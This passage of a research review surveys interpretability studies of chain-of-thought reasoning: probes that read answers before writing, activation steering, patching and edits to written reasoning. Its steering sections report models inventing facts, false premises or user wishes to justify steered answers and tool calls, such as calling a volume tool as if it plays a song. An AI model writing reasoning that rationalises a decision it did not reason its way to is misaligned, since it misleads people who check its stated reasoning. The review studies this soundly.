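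Individual runs can be clearer. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python outputs, and the probe rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and the text and the probe both switched to another answer at around the same step. So we can't tell from timing alone whether writing the sentence changed the state or the state changed first and produced the sentence.

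### Sums that the model works out as it writes

On arithmetic problems, the answer mostly hasn't formed inside the model before it starts writing its reasoning. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked whether models find an answer before explaining it or while explaining it. The final version of the study appeared in 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt led the model to copy out both equations, write "B = 5", repeat the equation for A, substitute 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5" and finish with "A = 6".

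Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, token position and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested them on 2,000 others. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe at any position and layer predicted A correctly in 17.9% of cases and B in 50.5%. During the writing, accuracy reached 100% for both variables. It passed 90% for B in the equation "B = 5" and for A in "A = 6". Eight other models gave similar results, and no probe in any of the nine models predicted A correctly in more than 26% of cases before the writing began.

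Early probe accuracy for A was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models. This is probably the accuracy of a probe that always outputs the most common digit, which would mean it had detected nothing about A. For B, which needs only one addition, early accuracy ranged from 29% to 67%. So the models had apparently done part of the one-step sum while reading the problem, but almost none of the two-step sum.

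Kudo and colleagues then used patching to test which states the answer depended on. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a second problem with different numbers and copied the states from that run into the original run, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the original text fixed. A patch succeeded if the model then produced the correct number for the second problem.

Patches to the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while patches to the problem statement had little effect. The model also relied mostly on recent steps. Changing the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" required patching the states at "B = 5". Patching the slightly earlier "B = 2 + 3" didn't change it, which suggests that the model copied the result it had written instead of adding the numbers again.

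These interventions are weaker evidence about the role of the problem statement than they seem. The written reasoning starts by copying out the problem, so the model had a second, unaltered copy of "B = 2 + 3" nearer in the text, and patching the original was unlikely to have much effect. Because the text was kept fixed, the early states also couldn't affect the answer by changing what the model wrote, a route that Kudo and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. Their evidence that the reasoning is faithful therefore covers how the written steps lead to the answer, but not what led the model to write those steps.

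In another test, the examples in the prompt gave the answer immediately, with no steps. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the problems, and the early probe accuracy for A rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. The model could do much of this arithmetic without writing out the steps, but it did less of it in advance when the examples included them.

### Predicting success without having the answer

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, but not what that answer would be. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three collections of mathematics problems. The probe, a small neural network, read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It was right in 60.0% to 76.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama on olympiad problems, reading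 more of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which was 76.4% at the start and 75.9% at the end.

Afzal and colleagues suggest that the early states may already contain the final answer. Their other results make this doubtful for the olympiad problems. Llama solved half of one problem set with written reasoning but only 17.7% without it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning 30% of the way through and told the model to answer, only 21 of 100 answers matched the one it gave when left to finish. The state at the end of the prompt seems to indicate whether the model can solve this kind of problem, but the model still has to work out the answer.

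### Why the findings are compatible

Most of these results make sense if the answer appears early when a single forward pass is enough to find it. Recalling a historical term may take only one pass, so the answer can be in the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. A sum with two dependent steps is harder to fit into one pass, and a graduate-level chemistry question may need many more steps. Cox and colleagues' probes, which they read before any reasoning, also fit this explanation. Kudo and colleagues point out that those probes did well on sports questions but struggled on a logical deduction task.

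Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference within one small model, Qwen3-4B. It settled on an answer at about token 5 when asked whether one sum was larger than another, compared with token 26 when asked whether a sum was even. It may have compared the rough sizes of the numbers straight away, which would also explain why it got only 84% of the comparisons right but all of the even-or-odd questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of the runs that ended with the right answer had it after one step.

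Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, disagree with Boppana and colleagues about difficulty. They forced an answer after every sentence in three models on four sets of problems and located the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B, and its position depended more on the model family than on the task. But they excluded every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Model family probably matters as well, since GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 also differed on GPQA-Diamond.

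Scalena and colleagues also found that in GPT-OSS-20B's runs on competition mathematics, the largest single-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The average of many runs that jump at different points rises smoothly, so a gradual curve like the one for GPQA-Diamond doesn't show that the answer formed gradually in any single run.

Li and colleagues found that when the answer appeared in the model's internal state matched when it appeared in the text less closely where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark). This is harder to reconcile with the difficulty account, because if reasoning helps when the answer isn't available beforehand, we would expect a closer match. However, the result depends heavily on one planning puzzle, ProsQA, and the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically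 significant. Their test also counted the answer as revealed once the correct option appeared anywhere in the text, even if the model was only listing the options. I would give this result less weight than the comparisons between easy and hard questions.

### How the readings go wrong, and the controls

A probe may pick up how hard a question looks. Afzal and colleagues checked this by training BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. On Llama's olympiad problems, before any reasoning, BERT reached 69.1% and the probe 76.4%, so the question's wording was enough to get almost three quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing. Afzal and colleagues also cut solutions off at 512 tokens, so the probe may predict failure only because it detects that the solution will be long.

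The way examples are labeled can also inflate a probe's accuracy. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in a model's reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow them. The probes were 99.9% accurate with labels from a keyword rule but 75.0% accurate with labels from a language model that judged each case, because the keyword labels partly reflected which kind of error had been planted.

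A probe can also do well by using position in the text, because late states usually go with settled answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position and training a second probe on them. The second probe can still use position, so only the real probe's margin over it is evidence about the individual state.

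A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. If the state contains a 2 and a 3, a powerful enough probe could add them and output 5 even if the model never computed the sum. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes and made sure that no sum in the test set had appeared in training, so the probes couldn't memorise results, but a linear probe could still add. If a state encodes the total of two numbers as a linear quantity $x$, a linear probe that gives each digit $k$ the score $kx - k^2/2$ will pick the digit nearest to $x$. Their problems mix plus and minus signs, which makes this harder. A probe that did the arithmetic itself would only make answers look earlier than they are, so this can't explain why A was missing, though it might explain some of the early accuracy for B.

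The attention probe in *Reasoning Theater* is more powerful, and it can combine information from different tokens. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. This doesn't show that the probe was unable to solve the questions itself, because no probe can predict random labels for new questions. Their comparison of layers is better evidence. In DeepSeek-R1, the probe succeeded only from about layer 20 onwards, although the earlier layers also contain the words of the question. In GPT-OSS, the probe also had some success on the first few layers, so the comparison is weaker evidence there.

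**Unbalanced answers.** Llama solved only 22% of the olympiad problems before Afzal and colleagues balanced the set. A probe that always predicted failure would have been right 78% of the time, more often than their actual probe was on the balanced data. Researchers can balance the classes, as they did, or report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer alongside the probe's.

**Distorted forced answers.** Forcing a model to answer early can change its answer. When Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama's olympiad solutions 99% of the way through, only 57 of 100 answers matched the final one, so the instruction to stop must have disrupted some nearly complete answers. In two of the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. Agreement between the probe and the forced answers is therefore stronger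 evidence than either alone.

Probes can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. Kudo and colleagues' probes could partly read the value of B from Qwen2.5-7B's internal states at the problem statement, but patching those states had almost no effect on the "B = 5" that the model wrote. Jia and Mu could predict how a model would respond to a planted error, but steering along a single probe direction didn't change the response in 11,556 attempts.

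Li and colleagues tested for use by subtracting the direction $d$ of the answer token from the state $h$,

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d,$$

and counting how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong. The largest effect was 55%, in a 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA. They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the most effect, on only 20 questions for each combination of large model and benchmark. A strength of 1 removes the component, but a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. An effect at that strength shows that the model is sensitive to the direction, which is weaker than showing that it normally relies on the answer stored there.

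## Changing the internal state and reading what the model then writes

A probe may find an answer in a model's internal state before the reasoning starts, but that doesn't show that the early answer affects the text. Researchers can test this by changing the state while the model writes and keeping the prompt the same. If the reasoning or the answer shifts accordingly, and equally strong changes to the state in other directions have much less effect, the representation can influence what the model writes.

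### The procedure

1. Sort a few hundred of the model's runs by outcome, average the internal states at one position for each group, and subtract: $w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$. The weights of a trained probe can serve as the vector instead.
2. Choose a layer, using questions that won't appear in the final test.
3. On new questions, add $\alpha w$ to the state at that layer while the model writes. Try a range of strengths $\alpha$, including zero, which shows how many answers change through sampling alone.
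4. Repeat with random vectors of the same length, and with a vector for some unrelated distinction.
5. Count changed answers, changed reasoning and broken text separately.

The position in step 1 matters. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that makes a model backtrack. States from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking gave a stronger vector than states from the backtracking itself. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) similarly found that probes trained on finished answers detected a behaviour, such as refusing a request, once it was in the text, but predicted it poorly from earlier reasoning. A vector built from finished answers may therefore capture what the text already contains rather than what the model is about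 to do.

A steering strength of 5 can't be interpreted by itself, because vectors and layers differ in scale. *COMPASS* (2026) measures strength in standard deviations of the model's ordinary activity along the steering direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compares vectors at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

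Random vectors used as controls can also change what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the rate of social events in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The vectors under test shifted the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the result held, but a weaker effect might not have. It's safer to draw a new random vector for each question.

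Broken text can distort the flip rate, the share of runs in which steering changes the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 steered runs are gibberish and 30 of the other 40 change their answer. The flip rate is then 75% if only the readable runs are counted, but 30% if all runs are. Real experiments can produce even more broken text. When Kortukov and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B in the usual way, almost every output was broken for three of the six behaviours they studied.

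### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five models in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the post-hoc reasoning study discussed above. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to reason at length before answering. Each of the four tasks had two possible answers and used 500 questions for building the vectors and 500 for testing.

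The table gives the probes' accuracy before any reasoning as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" run above a random "no" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The last column shows how much written reasoning helped the larger Gemma model.

| Task | Probe AUC, range over five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
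| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.999 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the model most needed to write.

Cox and colleagues steered models only on questions they had answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer and at every position after the prompt. Steering along the probe's direction changed the answer in over 50% of cases. Random vectors alone can change about half of the answers, so the margin over them is more informative. That margin was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B because random vectors had less effect on those two models, not because the probe directions were unusually effective.

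Steering also changed what the models wrote on the way to the answer. One question was whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. Steered towards "yes", a model writes that Messi is a basketball player, and since free throws belong to basketball, "yes" follows. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. They had GPT-5-mini check each wrong answer for false premises and for whether the conclusion followed. To test the judge's consistency, they drew 200 of these cases at random and ran it again. Its first set of labels gives a rough idea of how common each pattern was:

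| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 | 40 |
| **Some premise false** | 47 | 108 |

The 47 cases in the bottom left, less than a quarter of the total, fit the Messi pattern. In the top right, the model's answer contradicted its own correct reasoning. Gemma 2 2B, for example, wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they are. The five cases in the top left must be mistakes by the judge, since sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer. On the second run, the judge gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

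More than half of the cases had both faults, and many of these were probably just damaged text. At a strength of 12, Qwen 2.5 3B defended a wrong answer with the non-existent word "choyevness". Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to pick the falsehood that supports the steered answer. Their argument is convincing for the Messi case, where a general tendency to write falsehoods would rarely produce the one sport that fits. It doesn't explain the 108 cases in the bottom right, a pattern that became more common as the steering got stronger.

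The vector may change what the model recalls about Messi as well as which answer it prefers. When Cox and colleagues used the unembedding to convert the vectors into word scores, the top words were general concepts such as "impossible", not answer labels. A push towards "plausible" might therefore affect both how the model retrieves a fact and how it judges the sentence. Either way, the internal state shapes the text, but the false premise would be a justification written after the fact only if the vector changed the preferred answer.

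The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning-trained model Cox and colleagues tried. Its probes were worse on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written tokens. Scalena and colleagues found that this model's confidence jumps late in its reasoning, which fits that explanation, but the steering method may also just be poorly suited to this model.

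### Decisions to call a tool

Steering does work on some reasoning-trained models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, which means writing a request to another program, such as a weather service. They used two sets of problems, When2Call and BFCL, in which calling a tool is only sometimes the right action.

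Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the model's decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and problem set, and above 0.95 in three. The probe's accuracy dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete, then recovered. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

A probe may partly be detecting whether the listed tools suit the request, which is visible in the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) checks for this kind of effect in a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation, using a classifier that reads only the text for comparison. When the model did not reason first, its internal state predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. When it did, its internal state predicted the decision little better than the text did until late in the reasoning,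 so not every reasoning-trained model decides before it writes.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered 100 new problems in each direction. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the highest strength.

| | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, When2Call** | 49% | 62% |
| **Same, reasoning switched off** | 18% | 29% |
| **Qwen3-4B, BFCL** | 26% | 53% |
| **Same, reasoning switched off** | 20% | 27% |
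| **GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call** | 11% | 21% |
| **GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL** | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7 to 79%, but the lowest figure at full strength is 11%. As a control, the researchers steered the model with a true/false vector from an unrelated logic task, and no decisions flipped.

Steering flipped more decisions when Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, and in three of the four comparisons it flipped about twice as many or more. This counts against the view that the text only reports a decision the model has already made, because reasoning should then make little difference to the flip rate. The steered text may have strengthened the effect, with each biased sentence making the next more likely. But a longer text also gives the vector more positions to act on, so the comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves contributed.

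The reasoning usually got longer under steering. In runs that flipped, it grew by 5% to 102%, depending on the model, problem set and direction. In runs that kept their original action, the change ranged from 5% shorter to more than twice as long. In all eight combinations, the problems that flipped were ones on which the model had reasoned for longer without steering, although in one combination the difference was very small. Those problems typically took 400 to 700 tokens, compared with 150 to 300 for the problems that did not flip in Qwen3-4B and GLM. Steering seems to work best where the model is less settled on an action to begin with.

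Sadeghi and Becker found the same thing with factual questions. They steered three models towards "unknown" on questions the models had got wrong. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where their wrong answers had varied from sample to sample, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept giving the same wrong answer.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original. Adding up the flipped runs on which both judges agreed gives very different results for the two directions:

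| How the steered reasoning changed | Call induced (161 runs) | Call suppressed (88 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged at much greater length | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued smoothly for the new action | 1 | 23 |

In one tool call induced by steering, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but called the tool as if doing so would play the song, setting the volume to 100.

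Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the model often rationalises the flip in its text instead of resisting it. It did so in 97% of the induced calls, but in few of the suppressed ones. The problems probably explain the difference, because a model that calls an unsuitable tool has to invent a reason, whereas a model that holds back can always ask for more details. In the runs that didn't flip, the model rarely resisted by arguing. The judges saw no meaningful difference from the original in 239 of these 353 runs, and longer hedging with the same final action in 104. The judges knew which way the researchers had steered, which may have influenced their labels.

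### Steering doubt and backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues steered how a model reasons rather than what it concludes. They used three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had GPT-4o label passages of their reasoning on 500 tasks. For each behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example, they averaged the model's internal states over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the reasoning.

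To choose a layer, the researchers estimated from gradients how much adding the vector would change the next token's probabilities. They skipped early layers, where the vectors mostly encoded particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

The vector might work simply by raising the score of the word "Wait", which the model then writes and has to continue from. Ward and colleagues checked this for backtracking by multiplying their vector by the unembedding, and found that it didn't favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favour those words but were worse at producing backtracking.

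They also compared the vector with five other changes, including random noise, an amplified copy of the state and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector clearly had the largest effect. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, in text that still seemed coherent, so even a nonspecific disturbance can produce text that looks like doubt.

Ward and colleagues also computed the vector from Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which the reasoning model was trained. This vector made the reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on Llama. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, which apparently changed how later computation uses it. So whether a representation affects the text also depends on the rest of the model.

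### Directions that are easy to read and hard to steer with

A direction that predicts an outcome well can be a poor one for changing it. In an invented example, the state consists of two numbers. The first averages 2 higher in "yes" runs than in "no" runs, and the second averages 1 higher. Within each group, the variance is 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. A push of length 1 in this direction moves the first number by only 0.12, while the same push along the mean difference, (2, 1), moves it by 0.89. If later layers use the first number, the mean difference is the better direction for steering, even though it predicts the answer less well.

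Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the classifier and a large one gives the mean difference. They tried truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten layers, and in 59 of 60 combinations the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best one for probing. The mean difference wasn't always the best choice, however. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, though the advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts served for both probing and steering.

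Reasoning poses an extra difficulty because a correct solution needs specific content. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers from a set of six to reach a target and can return to an earlier step. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can reach 425 as 10 × 50 − 75. Early in a run, probes predicted better than chance whether it would end correctly, and by the end their AUC was about 0.94.

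The researchers then looked for a vector that would make the model succeed more often. They tried probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely. They tested these at many positions and in every type of component, but none gave a consistent gain. Among 256 test problems, steering some attention heads with the mean difference corrected five wrong answers but made four right answers wrong. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Repeated steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did change how long the model wrote and how often it backtracked.

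The test is too small to detect an improvement of a percentage point or two, and a tiny model trained on one puzzle may not resemble a large language model. Some labels for individual steps may also be wrong. The paper gives 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end in the puzzle above, but 450 − (3 × 50 ÷ 10 + 10) = 425. If the labelling program missed solutions like this, some steps are mislabelled, though the labels for final answers aren't affected.

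Still, the result makes sense, because a vector that makes the state resemble that of a successful run doesn't specify which numbers to multiply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in small tests of seven ways to choose a correctness direction.

Some steering does improve reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that adds a different vector in each phase of the reasoning. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%, correcting 38.7% of the wrong runs and making 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Although late states are easier to classify, steering early often worked better than steering late, probably because more of the text was still to be written. Llama could already solve most of these problems, so it may have needed only a better habit of reasoning, which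 a single vector can plausibly encode.

### What a flip proves

If steering along a direction flips the model's answer and the controls don't, the model's output is sensitive to that direction. Three doubts remain about whether this is evidence about the model's ordinary reasoning.

**The vector may push the answer tokens directly.** Cox and colleagues added their vector at every position after the prompt, including the answer itself. When a model reasons correctly about limes and then answers wrongly, the vector may have overridden an early belief, or it may only have made the wrong answer word more likely at the end. They acknowledge this possibility and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase.

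That test is necessary but not sufficient, because the cache still holds the steered states from earlier positions, and these can affect the answer. An experimenter can rule this out by deleting the cache and having the unsteered model reread the steered text. If the answer still flips, the text alone can produce the effect. A return to the original answer means that the effect depended on the steered states.

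**The push may take the state outside its normal range.** By the paper's formula, a strength of 1 moves a state by the entire average gap between "yes" and "no" runs. Cox and colleagues tried strengths from 2 to 20. Esakkiraja and colleagues used 4 to 30, which would move the state further unless they rescaled the vector first. Such a push might trigger computations the model never uses on ordinary text.

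*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing one part of a state with a natural value can still move the whole state outside its natural range. If natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, $1.41r$ from its centre. Leaving the range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the result is misleading if the new state activates a normally dormant pathway that happens to produce the expected answer.

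The simplest check is to start well below a strength of 1 and see whether the effect grows steadily or appears only when the text begins to break down. Researchers can also measure how far the altered state lies from ordinary ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural spread in each direction, and by default flags any distance above 2. That threshold is too low for a full residual vector. With $d$ dimensions, an ordinary state typically lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the average, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The threshold should therefore be based on the model's own unaltered states.

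Other methods are designed to avoid this problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the model's natural states and moves the state along that surface instead of in a straight line. Kortukov and colleagues have the model write several candidate sentences. They read the state after each one with a probe that predicts future behaviour, and keep the sentence with the highest or lowest score. They never edit the state directly, so the model reaches every state through its own writing. In one test, this changed how often a model chose a smaller immediate reward from 46% of cases to 5% or 89%, depending on the direction, with no broken outputs. But the text changes along with the state, so the method can't show which of them caused the change in behaviour.

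**A representation that can drive the text may not usually do so.** Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction reliably caused backtracking when they added it at moderate strength. In ordinary runs, however, it was active much of the time, including where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The researchers suspect it is one of several signals the model combines.

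To test how much a model normally relies on a representation, an experimenter can remove it from ordinary runs instead of adding more of it. This means setting the state's component along the direction to its average value, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the usual behaviour disappears. If a push of one natural standard deviation changes the chance of "yes" by only 2 percentage points, the direction explains little of what the model normally does, even if a push of twenty standard deviations flips every answer. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both added or subtracted multiples of the gap, so their results show how an early leaning can affect the reasoning, but not how much of the reasoning it normally determines.

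## Changing the written reasoning and measuring what changes inside

In steering, researchers change a model's internal state and let the model generate text from it. In the reverse experiment, they edit the text, run the model on the edited version, and check what the new internal states contain. Any edit will almost certainly change the states in some way, so researchers need to predict a specific change, for example that a probe that decoded 42 at a later token will now decode 44.

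The table starts with the bluntest edit and ends with the one that gives the strongest evidence.

| Edit | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | Whether the model has an answer without it | The model also loses positions at which to compute |
| Truncate it and force an answer | Which answer is available at that point | A later step may matter but have been certain to follow |
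| Insert an error | Whether later steps use the altered content | The model may repair or disregard the error |
| Paraphrase it | Whether the exact wording matters | The paraphrase may add or drop content |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | Whether extra computation helps without meaning | Long runs of dots are unlike ordinary text |
| Resample one sentence | How much that sentence changes what follows | The same idea may return a few sentences later |

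### The tests of 2023 and what replaced them

Lanham and colleagues introduced four tests of written reasoning and ran them on one model with 175 billion parameters: truncating the reasoning, inserting errors, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. The full reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra word problems, but in less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so neither extra computation alone nor a code hidden in the wording explained why reasoning helped this model.

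A model can also depend on its reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but truncating the reasoning changed more answers than on any other set except algebra.

One of their examples shows why counting changed answers isn't enough. In a fictional country, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then correctly calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is nearer to 6%. This counts as reliance on the text because the answer changed, but the final choice didn't follow from the text.

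Later work has changed most of these tests. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole reasoning with a single "..." because non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. This no longer keeps the length constant, so it removes most of the computation along with the meaning. In studies of long reasoning, resampling has largely replaced truncation and inserted errors. Newer experiments also measure the model's internal state after the edit, which the 2023 tests did not.

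### How the state changes during writing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, studied seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from the newly pretrained model to versions trained to reason at length. They tested the models on two kinds of logic puzzle, mathematics problems and, as a control, factual questions that need little reasoning. They measured "representation quality", the accuracy with which a probe predicts the correct answer from the top-layer state at the latest token.

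Training for reasoning had made little difference to representation quality before the models wrote anything. On the hardest true/false logic puzzles, a probe on the best reasoning-trained version was 2 percentage points more accurate than one on the pretrained model, but that version's written answers were 30 points more accurate. Most of the improvement must have come during the writing. Representation quality generally rose on the hard problems as the better models wrote. It stayed about level on the factual questions and tended to fall on an easy logic task, where the probe was almost perfect at the start.

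Before the model wrote its reasoning, a probe of its internal state predicted poorly whether it would succeed, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59 (0.5 is chance) across three hard tasks and two models. After the reasoning, the AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The probe's readings before and after the reasoning were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 to 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues' result fits the view that answers to hard problems mostly form during the writing. It doesn't justify their stronger conclusion that the writing builds the solution independently of the initial state, partly because their probe predicts the correct answer, whereas the answer-first hypothesis is about the answer the model will eventually give. The early readings are also noisy. On the hardest true/false puzzles, the pretrained model's probe was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and such a noisy reading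 can't correlate strongly with anything.

### Keeping the length and changing the meaning

To find out what changes the state, the researchers gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same question followed by different texts. Some texts were reasoning about the problem, written by the model itself, its pretrained version, or a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The controls were a row of dots, reasoning about an unrelated problem, and the question repeated up to five times. The dots and the unrelated reasoning were as long as the model's own text.

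None of the controls improved representation quality. Reasoning about the problem changed it, and the effect depended on which model had written the reasoning. When the model read another version's reasoning, its representation quality came closer to that version's than to its own usual level. Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 also improved the pretrained model's representations. Since the reading model's weights stayed fixed and two of the controls matched the reasoning in length, this is good evidence that the text's meaning drives the representation.

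The probe may be detecting only that the reader has read the correct answer, since a strong model's text states it more often. The result therefore doesn't show that the reader worked anything out. Removing every sentence that gives away the answer would test this explanation. The dots fail only in models without suitable training, since other models can learn to compute over meaningless filler.

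### Better states at generated tokens

Even a text that adds no obvious solution can go with a more informative state. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They then checked whether captions of similar-looking images had similar internal states. If $u_i$ is the model's state for caption $i$ and $v_i$ is a vision model's vector for the matching image, they compute two tables of similarities,

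$$K_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j, \qquad L_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j,$$

and score how well the tables agree. A score of 1 means that the two are the same up to scale, and unrelated tables score about 0. States averaged over the generated tokens scored 0.410, and states averaged over the prompt tokens scored 0.184.

This comparison shows only an association, because the researchers didn't change the text. Unlike most prompt tokens, generated tokens can attend to the whole caption, and they often contain facts that the caption lacks. Either difference could raise the score. To check whether averaging alone could explain the benefit of combining tokens, the researchers shuffled the images among the captions, and the benefit disappeared. But the score describes how 1,024 states relate to one another, so it can't show that the model uses this structure.

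In a second experiment, the researchers did change the text, by switching off the model's long reasoning and inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its response. The score rose sharply at that phrase, before the text had mentioned anything about the scene. This is evidence that words can usefully change the model's internal state. To attribute the effect to the phrase's meaning, an experimenter would also have to insert other stock phrases of the same length and find that they raise the score less.

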